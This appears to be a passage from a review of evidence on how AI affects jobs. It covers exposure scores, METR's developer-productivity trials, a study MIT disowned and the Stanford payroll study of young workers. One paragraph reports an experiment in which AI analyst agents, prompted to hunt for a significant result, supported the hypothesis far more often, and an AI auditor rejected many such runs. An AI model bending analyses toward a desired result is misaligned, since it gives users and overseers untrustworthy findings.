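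However, averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. They probably learned from many of the same articles about which jobs AI threatens, and their ratings may partly repeat those articles. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue for ratings that draw on outside evidence rather than a model's unaided judgement. The British data provide some reassurance. Among workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs, reported use of AI rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024, while in the least exposed fifth it stayed below 10%. The index also correlates about as well with the 2023 ratings made by humans as with those made by GPT-4. Neither check is conclusive, since workers and human raters may have read the same articles too.

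### Why the rater matters for job adverts but not for pay

Henseke and colleagues then used their scores to study pay and job adverts, running each analysis nine times, once with each model's ratings. The table shows how the difference between a job at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th changed after ChatGPT's release.

| Outcome | Combined estimate | Results under the nine raters | Share of the uncertainty due to the rater |
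|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | −2% | All negative and significant, from −2.2% to −1.8% | 5% |
| New job adverts | −13% | All negative and significant | 92% |
| New job adverts, allowing for remote work | +10%, not significant | Seven positive and significant, up to +18%; two slightly negative | 98% |

The pay result barely depends on which rater scored the occupations. But a researcher who controlled for remote work and used only one model as the rater could have reported either a clear increase in job adverts or no change, depending on the model.

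Remote work causes the trouble because jobs that people can do from home are mostly the ones that AI models rate as exposed. Across British occupations the correlation between the two is 0.82. Allowing for remote work means comparing occupations that differ in exposure but not in how easily people can do them from home, and only about a third of the variation in exposure is left (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). The models disagree much more about this remaining third. Suppose two of them have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.82 with remote work. On the part that remote work does not explain, their correlation is

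(0.85 − 0.82²) / (1 − 0.82²) = 0.54.

Two ratings that look almost the same can therefore be quite different once a control removes what they have in common. The pay analysis didn't control for remote work, so it used the whole ranking, including the large differences between office and manual jobs that all nine models' ratings share.

More data reduces the error from chance but not the error from disagreement among the raters. The pay analysis compares 89 occupational groups, and chance gives it a standard error of roughly 0.7 percentage points, much more than disagreement among the raters adds. The advert analysis has more than a million combinations of occupation, district and quarter. Its standard error from chance is only about 1 point, compared with about 7 points from disagreement among the raters.

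The 98% is probably too high, though, because the standard errors for adverts treat each occupation in each district as separate evidence. Gao and Xiao's agents found the same mistake in one of the management papers. Correcting it would leave the spread of the nine estimates the same but increase the uncertainty due to chance, so some of the seven significant results might no longer be significant.

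The pay result is stable, but that doesn't show that AI caused it. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations was already narrowing between 2017 and 2021. The narrowing paused, then resumed in 2024. Henseke and colleagues do not attribute either the pay result or the advert result to AI.

### Whose conversations the logs contain

Scores based on chat logs have a different weakness, because the people who use a particular AI system are not a cross-section of the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment, but in February 2026 they accounted for 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude and 52% of businesses' use of Claude through their own software. Food preparation and serving workers hold 8.8% of jobs but accounted for 0.7% of the consumer conversations.

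Yin and Ogut express this imbalance as a ratio, ψ (psi), which is an occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of employment. Leaving aside random noise and differences in which tasks people bring to the chatbot, they write

measured exposure = ψ × true exposure.

For computer occupations ψ is 32.3 / 3.4 = 9.5, and for food workers it is 0.7 / 8.8 = 0.08. If the true exposure of the two groups were 0.6 and 0.2, a ratio of three to one, the measured values would be 5.7 and 0.016, a ratio of about 350 to one. Because the occupations that use Claude most also tend to be those where AI is most applicable, this error exaggerates the differences between occupations, whereas ordinary random measurement error would blur them. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not correct it.

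Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024 to estimate the change in employment after 2022 several times, changing only the exposure score. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points, with the largest estimate 1.9 times the smallest. Both of these estimates used scores based on logs from the consumer version of Claude, the smallest from December 2024 and the largest from 14 months later, in February 2026.

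Consumer and business logs gave opposite signs when Yin and Ogut combined them with the 2023 task ratings. The estimates were between −0.08 and −0.10 points for consumer logs and between +0.02 and +0.06 for business logs, but none of the positive estimates differs significantly from zero. When they used the business logs without the task ratings, the estimates were clearly negative, at about −0.15.

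They propose dividing the measured exposure by ψ, so that each occupation counts according to its share of the workforce. With Anthropic's combined score, this correction shrank the estimated fall in employment by 93%, from 0.139 points to 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero. With Microsoft's score, the estimate shrank by 42%, from 0.191 to 0.110, and remained significant. The difference fits their explanation, since Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely than Claude's do.

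The correction may remove too much. Programmers use Claude heavily partly because it is good at programming, and if AI is changing their work more than other people's, some of the imbalance reflects real exposure. In Yin and Ogut's own data, occupations with a high ψ are also those where more workers report using AI in surveys. After the correction, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, which are all very large, so the corrected score may partly measure size. It seems safer to treat the two estimates as a range, as Yin and Ogut do, than to assume the smaller one is right. Six of their ten scores also showed a pre-trend, so even the range describes an association and not an effect of AI.

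### When measures agree and still mislead

The Stanford payroll study looks much less fragile than these results suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use GPT-4's version of the 2023 task ratings, but they also tried five alternatives: the Anthropic Economic Index, Microsoft's Copilot score, two scores by Felten and colleagues, and a 2018 score for how suitable tasks are for machine learning. The gap between more and less exposed young workers persisted with all five. This is good evidence that the gap does not depend on using GPT-4's ratings, especially as the 2018 score and one of Felten's are older than ChatGPT.

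The agreement is less surprising given that the 19% figure compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three. Almost any score puts office jobs in the first group and manual jobs in the second. In the British study, the two more skilled groups of occupations were on average 37 percentiles above the two less skilled ones, and no model put the gap below 31. The difference between the top two groups was only four percentiles, and two of the nine models reversed it. Changing the score therefore won't overturn a finding that depends on the broad division, but it may overturn one that depends on differences among office jobs. For the same reason, agreement among the scores can't rule out remote work as a cause, or anything else that affected office jobs as a whole.

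The Stanford paper's version of the Anthropic index adjusts for the number of people in each occupation, so that large occupations do not look exposed merely because they are large. The result is essentially Claude use per worker, the same as Yin and Ogut's ψ. It still depends on which occupations happen to use Claude.

Two rankings can also be highly correlated even when many occupations change position. The first and latest releases of the Anthropic index had a rank correlation of 0.85, yet 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Averages over hundreds of occupations may still be reliable despite these changes, but a student choosing a career, or an official deciding which occupations qualify for retraining money, needs the positions of particular occupations to be right.

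Asking workers directly avoids the bias in who uses a given chatbot, but it does not settle which score to use. Yin and Ogut compared several scores with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Occupations with more AI use in the survey by Bick and his co-authors had faster projected growth, by 1.67 percentage points for each standard deviation. With Anthropic's combined score, more exposed occupations had slower projected growth. The results may differ because the survey measures whether workers have adopted AI, and growing occupations may adopt it sooner. Bick and his co-authors also found that in most occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of the workers do. An occupational score gives the same number to workers who use AI every day and workers in the same occupation who have never tried it.

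## Controlled experiments on workers' output

Experiments avoid some of the problems with exposure scores, because the researchers know which workers had AI. If they assign access to AI at random, confounders such as interest rates affect both groups alike. But researchers must still decide how to measure output, and the workers who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Both problems have become serious in studies of programmers.

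### The first experiments

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran one of the earliest experiments, published in 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. The average time fell by 40%, and the quality of the work rose by 18%.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The company rolled out the assistant in stages rather than through a randomised trial, and the economists compared agents who had it with those who did not have it yet. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the two groups' output would have followed parallel trends without the assistant. In both studies the less skilled workers gained most. This might make beginners more attractive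 to employers, but employers may also need fewer of them if each gets more done.

Experiments on programmers also found gains. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut completion time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Of the 4,867 developers in these trials, a random subset got an assistant that suggests code as they type, and they completed 26% more tasks. Even with this many participants, the standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%.

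### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, saw weaknesses in both laboratory and field experiments. Laboratory tasks tend to be small and self-contained. In one well-known experiment, which found a 56% speed-up, developers wrote a very basic web server, probably much like code the AI had seen in training. Field experiments use real work, but they measure output by counting things like lines of code or pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to review). AI can raise those counts without developers getting more done, because its code may be wordier or developers may split their work into smaller pieces.

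Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, set the tasks first and then measured how long they took. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers averaged five years' experience on them. Each developer listed real bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, reported their own hours and earned $150 an hour.

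The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. This implies that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with AI allowed. The developers had predicted 76 minutes, and after the study they still estimated 80. Economists and machine-learning experts made less accurate forecasts, of 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

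The gap between workers' beliefs and measured results is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much AI helps them. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

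Why did AI slow the developers down? In the screen recordings, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed, and more on writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- developers expected too much of AI and so used it when it didn't help
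- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI was unreliable
- it lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had

The researchers call this evidence speculative because the subgroups were too small for proper tests. But much ordinary programming lacks several of these conditions, and they warn that AI could substantially speed up work on a small new project.

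The result depended on the measure used. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per predicted hour of work when AI was allowed, so counting lines could have shown a large gain in the same trial. The size of the slowdown also depended on the estimator. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. The published figure of 19% is smaller because it adjusts for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions.

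METR's data also produced the widest gap between prompts in Bertran and colleagues' experiment with AI analysts. The agents had to decide whether AI increases the time a task takes. Support for that hypothesis differed by 66 percentage points between the most sceptical of five prompts and the most encouraging one, which openly invited the agent to hunt for a significant result. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible made only a modest difference, while telling it to look for support had a larger effect. The AI auditor passed 3,303 of the experiment's 4,946 runs. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most encouraging prompt, compared with 21% of those with the most sceptical one.

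This shows that when the interval starts at +2%, a different set of controls or a different standard error can be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. It is weaker evidence against the estimate itself, because Becker and colleagues found similar slowdowns with other estimators and other measures of time.

### The follow-up trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the data gave an unreliable signal and that they would redesign the study.

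| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates are null results, but the main problem is that the trial was missing the developers and tasks that AI probably helps most. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers refused to take part. If those who refused gain the most from AI, the trial would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

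Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks also makes the speed-up look too small. Some developers didn't finish tasks after the coin toss had ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, work without AI would look quicker than it was, which would also understate the benefit of AI.

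It is less clear which way other problems bias the estimates. Some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited. Recording the whole wait would make the task with AI look slower than it should, while recording only the minutes they remembered spending on it could make it look too fast. Some developers also chose different kinds of work because AI was good at it. Time saved on those tasks may overstate the value of AI, since they might never have done them without it. METR thinks that the selection of developers and tasks matters most, and that the estimates are therefore probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

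An outside reanalysis gives some idea of how much selection could matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster. TFD arrived at a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those observed. TFD acknowledges that this is an illustration rather than an estimate, and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. The true speed-up could also be higher than 20%, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data.

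Even among returning developers, the estimated effect of AI changed from 19% slower to 18% faster. Chance is not a very good explanation for the change, because the difference between the estimates is a little over twice its standard error if the two samples are treated as independent. The second result would count against the first only if both studies had asked the same question under similar conditions. By the second study, the AI tools had improved, the pay was a third of what it had been, and most of the participants were new and worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they had chosen to do so. AI may really have slowed these developers down in the spring of 2025 and sped them up by the end of the year.

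Selection also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended projects were also left out, though AI might have helped more with them. So the 19% figure may apply only to the tasks that developers were willing to submit.

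METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In this pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not withhold tasks, because they all worked on the same one. But the researchers again picked that single task, and the experiment cannot show how either group would have done without AI. The early experiments' comparison of work with and without AI is getting harder to repeat as more people refuse to work without it.

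### A study that MIT disowned

The checks so far rely on the data being genuine. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described a nearly ideal experiment, in which a large American company introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, but most became less satisfied with their work.

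The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic soon covered the paper, and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, called it "fantastic", according to Futurism. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* says The Economist, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service also cited it.

MIT said on 16 May 2025, in *Assuring an accurate research record*, that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom the paper had thanked in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on its findings. They had reported their concerns to MIT, which carried out a confidential review in early February. On 27 March and 1 April respectively, the Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank published the documents that Stanford listed, after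 the review had begun but before the public knew of it.

MIT has not disclosed which checks the paper failed, citing student privacy law and its own policy. The author had submitted it to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, but no journal had yet published it. Robustness tests would have helped little, because rerunning the code or trying other specifications assumes the data are genuine. Confirming where the data came from is difficult for outsiders when a study does not name the company, as is common in this field, so readers depend on the researchers and their institutions to have done it.

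### Why more output does not settle what happens to jobs

Even a perfect experiment on output could not establish the effect on employment. Suppose AI lets each translator at an agency do 25% more work. The agency could then do the same work with 20% fewer translators, since 1/1.25 = 0.8. If wages are its only cost and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, its prices also fall by 20%. Employment then depends on how much more translation customers buy at the lower price.

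| Increase in sales after the price cut | Translators needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 / 1.25 = 0.80 | −20% |
| 25% | 1.25 / 1.25 = 1.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.50 / 1.25 = 1.20 | +20% |

An experiment on the translators would find the same 25% gain in every row. If the agency kept its prices the same, customers would have no new reason to buy more, so the first row would be the most likely result.

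The gain on one task may also be much larger than the gain in finished work, because other steps can delay the finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately by the time the adopters started. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

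| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as a busy period began. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, found no difference in trends before adoption, and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These steps make it less likely that busy periods explain the effect, but they can't rule this out. Busy periods also would not easily explain why the effect shrinks so much from one stage to the next.

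They attribute the shrinkage to human work, such as reviewing code and preparing a release, that AI does not speed up as much. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that one could not replace the other at all. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose finished software depends equally on code and human effort (the equal weights are invented), and set both to 1 at the start:

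output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26%.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gets a much larger figure from the same kind of model. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and a new line is worth as much as an old one, total research output rises to about √8 = 2.8 times its earlier level. Kwa also argues that an eightfold increase would hardly be possible if code and other work were as hard to substitute for each other as Demirer and colleagues estimate. The weak point is the assumption that new lines are worth as much as old ones. In METR's first trial,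 developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. A correction from the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The correction could be larger still, since lines of code in the GitHub data grew six times as much as commits.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, although hardly at all in one of the four. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, for which demand could be quite different.

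In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026, the number had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times. Part of the rise occurred among all developers at once, whether or not they used AI, so its cause is unclear. By comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers link a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. Only 12% of that gain came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest came with continued use, so a short experiment would have missed most of it.

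The estimated gain depends on the method. When He and colleagues treated adoption as a single step, the average gain ranged from 14% to 42% across estimators. The two estimators that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave results near the bottom of that range, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12%, and not significant, in older ones. This is consistent with METR's finding of a slowdown on large, mature projects. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company gave its developers unlimited AI tools.

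With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not reveal code that will be hard to maintain.

Employment at this company did not depend in any simple way on output per person. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while pull requests per active developer grew 2.09 times, which implies that the number of people submitting code grew by about half. Some of them may have been managers who had returned to programming, so the increase does not measure hiring. Nor do the figures compare the number of programmers employed with the number the company would have employed without AI, as studies of payroll records try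 to do.

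## Payroll records and the decline in young workers' employment

Payroll records list the people employers pay, so they measure jobs directly instead of output per worker. For the Stanford payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. They kept only firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They excluded part-time workers and anyone aged 70 or over.

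The main advantage of this sample is its size. The government's household survey, the Current Population Survey, includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month, and its estimates for such small groups often jump by 20% from one month to the next. The payroll sample had at least 250,000 workers of that age every month, according to the November 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. ADP sorts more than 7,000 standard job titles into occupations. The researchers then give each occupation an exposure score, usually from GPT-4's version of the 2023 task ratings.

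### The six facts

The August 2026 version reports no widespread job losses in the payroll records. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The 19% gap among 22- to 25-year-olds does not appear among older workers. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. The researchers also report that the gap among young workers has widened since they first published in August 2025.

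The researchers' fourth fact is that the gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have left their employers less often, but firms have hired fewer new ones. Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so the headline decline means that fewer newcomers replaced them, not that they lost their jobs. A general hiring slowdown could explain some of the gap, since people in exposed occupations more often start work at 22 or later, after a degree. But the researchers found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree.

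For the fifth fact, the researchers used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly ask Claude to do tasks (automation) from those in which they mostly ask it for help. For workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with 9.8 percentage points lower employment growth. The difference was 3.6 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Asking for help had no significant association with young workers' employment and a small positive association with employment among workers over 40.

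Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on mechanism. It fits the idea that AI replaces beginners' work, but it has weaknesses. Claude classified the conversations, and the occupations with the highest share of helping uses include registered nurses and general maintenance workers, where employment may grow for reasons unrelated to AI. The regression also does not control for education, although doing so makes a large difference elsewhere in the study.

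The difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations has changed little, so employers seem to have changed how many young people they hire rather than how much they pay them. But base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are larger in the most exposed, high-income occupations, so total pay there could have changed without appearing in these figures.

### Where the 19% comes from

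Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both groups started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110:

89 / 110 = 0.81

The exposed group is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had also grown by 10%. It actually fell by 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group.

Some of that growth may consist of young people who could not find an exposed job. In November 2022 the exposed occupations employed 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample, and the other occupations employed 43. By June 2026 the numbers were 50.7 and 47.3. If 2 of the 47.3 would have taken an exposed job had they found one, counting them in the exposed group gives 52.7 and 45.3, and the gap shrinks from 19% to 12%. So 2 in 100 young workers taking a job in a different occupation can add 7 percentage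 points to the headline gap.

Both growth rates also come from firms that survived the whole period, and such firms tend to grow. Total employment at these firms rose by 6.3%, compared with 3.1% for all American non-farm payrolls. When the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, total employment fell by 3.7%, but the pattern among young workers looked similar.

A less obvious problem is that ADP has no job title for roughly 30% of workers. In the latest version, the researchers fill each gap with the worker's previous occupation code or, if there is none, the next one. With this method, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12%. It fell by 8% when they left the gaps unfilled and by 7% when they used only earlier codes. All three methods show a decline in the most exposed fifth and growth in the least exposed occupations, but the method they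 chose gives the largest decline.

One possible reason is that filling in missing codes with later ones adds workers to the early months of data but none to the final month, which makes employment seem to grow less. A worker with no job title in 2022 may have a code from a later month, but no later codes exist for the final month. If this affects all occupations about equally, it would mostly cancel out in the 19% figure, which is a ratio between two groups.

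The 19% figure also depends on its starting month, November 2022. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a public page that tracks the results, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 if the researchers' broadest set of controls is used, and earlier declines probably had causes other than AI. The 19% includes those earlier declines.

### Three headlines that do not form a series

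The study's first two headline figures, 13% and 16%, were calculated differently from the third, 19%, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the decline is steadily worsening.

| Version | Data up to | Headline | How the researchers calculated it | Simple gap on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most exposed fifth against least exposed fifth, adjusted for each firm's overall hiring | 15% |
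| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Same method | Not reported |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed fifths against the other three, without adjustment | 19% |

The last column gives the like-for-like change. The simple gap grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months.

The adjustment in the earlier versions accounts for differences in growth between firms, which can create a gap between exposed and less exposed workers. For example, a software company might have 80 exposed young workers and 20 less exposed ones, while a hospital has 20 exposed and 80 less exposed. If the company cuts both groups by 10% and the hospital expands both by 10%, exposed employment across the two employers falls from 100 to 94 and less exposed employment rises from 100 to 106. The simple gap is 11%, even though neither employer treated the two groups differently. The adjustment compares the groups only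 within each firm, so the adjusted gap is zero.

The adjustment can also remove too much. If the whole company shrank because customers used AI to write software instead of buying the company's, the adjustment would leave out that effect of AI. The simple and adjusted gaps therefore measure somewhat different things.

The earlier percentages are also slightly too high as measures of decline. The adjusted estimates are in log points, which are close to percentages when they are small. The 15 log point decline in the November 2025 version means exposed employment was 14% lower than it would otherwise have been (e^−0.15 = 0.86). The published 16% seems to be how much higher employment was in the less exposed group than in the exposed one (e^0.15 = 1.16). Similarly, the first version's 11.7 log points is a decline of about 11%, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 13%.

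An appendix to the latest version shows how the adjusted estimates have changed since. The table gives the change in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 relative to the least exposed fifth, in log points, with p-values in brackets.

| Version and choice of firms | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, original rules | −11.7 (0.02) | −10.5 (0.02) |
| August 2026, original rules | −5.3 (0.26) | −12.8 (0.02) |
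| August 2026, looser rules | −6.8 (0.03) | −11.3 (0.003) |

The original rules included only firms with at least ten workers in the age group being studied in every month and an average of about two in each exposure group. Under those rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth has fallen by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth has held up.

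Between the two versions, the researchers added 11 months of data and changed how they match and fill in occupation codes. The newer data probably didn't weaken the estimate, because the simple gap widened over those months. The changes in data processing are a more likely cause. That would fit Huntington-Klein and Portner's finding that data cleaning is a major source of disagreement among economists.

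The weaker estimate is compatible with both the original estimate of −11.7 log points and no effect, because its p-value of 0.26 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −15 to +4. The second most exposed fifth now shows a larger decline than the most exposed fifth, which is a little awkward for an explanation based on AI. But exposure scores separate office jobs from manual ones much better than they rank office jobs, so the order of the top two fifths is weak evidence either way.

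The adjusted result was one of the six facts in November 2025 but is no longer on the list. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the simple gap, which they say "requires no modeling choices". This is an overstatement, because they chose to compare the top two fifths with the other three, to fill in missing job codes with later ones, and to start the comparison in November 2022, whereas the previous version's regressions started from October. The simple gap is easier to understand and seems less sensitive to data processing, but the switch also replaced a weakened estimate with a larger one. The researchers were open about this and published both estimates together.

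### Twelve estimates of the same gap

The latest version contains enough results for a small multiverse analysis. The researchers calculated the percentage change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026 for each of about 600 occupations. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using two samples of firms and six sets of controls. This table gives the differences in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

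| Controls | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work, from job adverts | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Remote work, from the nature of the job | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, remote work (from adverts) and education | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

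All 12 estimates are negative, ranging from −19.3 to −5.1 with a median of −17.2. Eight are significant at the 5% level. The other four are the only ones that control for education, and they are the closest to zero. In the second most exposed fifth, eight estimates are also significant, and the four that control for education are again smaller.

Eight of the 12 results are significant, but that share depends on which controls the researchers happened to try. Two of the six sets of controls use different measures of remote work. If the researchers had instead tried two measures of education and one of remote work, and both education measures had given similar results, only six of the 12 would be significant.

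The estimates are not independent either. Any firm with records since 2018 also has records since 2021, so the two columns include many of the same workers. A chance fall in hiring at those firms would lower all 12 estimates.

The estimates in the set also don't vary several important choices. They all use GPT-4's exposure ratings and the same starting month, age group and method of filling in missing job codes. None adjusts for each firm's overall hiring. The four estimates for the most exposed fifth that do make this adjustment range from about −5 to −7 log points and differ in the firms they include. Adding them to the set would put more estimates at the weak end of the range.

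Some other choices made little difference. In the sample of firms with records since 2021, the gap was −19.0 points excluding computer occupations and −16.6 points excluding technology firms, so the decline is not confined to programmers. It also appears in every region of the United States, from −13.9 points in the Midwest to −25.6 points in the West.

The comparison with older workers is less clear than it appears in the list of facts. Among people aged 26 to 30, the gap without controls was −7.4 points and statistically significant in the sample of firms since 2021, but −4.8 points and not significant in the other sample. Estimates for people over 30 are mostly small.

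### Education as a confounder or a channel

Controlling for education reduces the estimated gap by about half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. Whether this is a reason to doubt AI's role depends on why education is linked to the decline.

The pandemic's disruption of schools and universities may be a confounder. Workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were roughly 16 to 19 in spring 2020. If employers found these workers less well prepared, they may have hired fewer of them for jobs that need a degree, regardless of what AI could do. This would also explain why older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. In that case, the smaller estimates are closer to the truth.

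Education may instead be part of how AI affects jobs. AI seems to be good at using knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, and graduate jobs rely heavily on such knowledge. An occupation's share of graduates would then partly measure its exposure to AI, even though the education figures date from 2017 and AI can't have changed them. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates would remove some of the effect that the researchers want to find.

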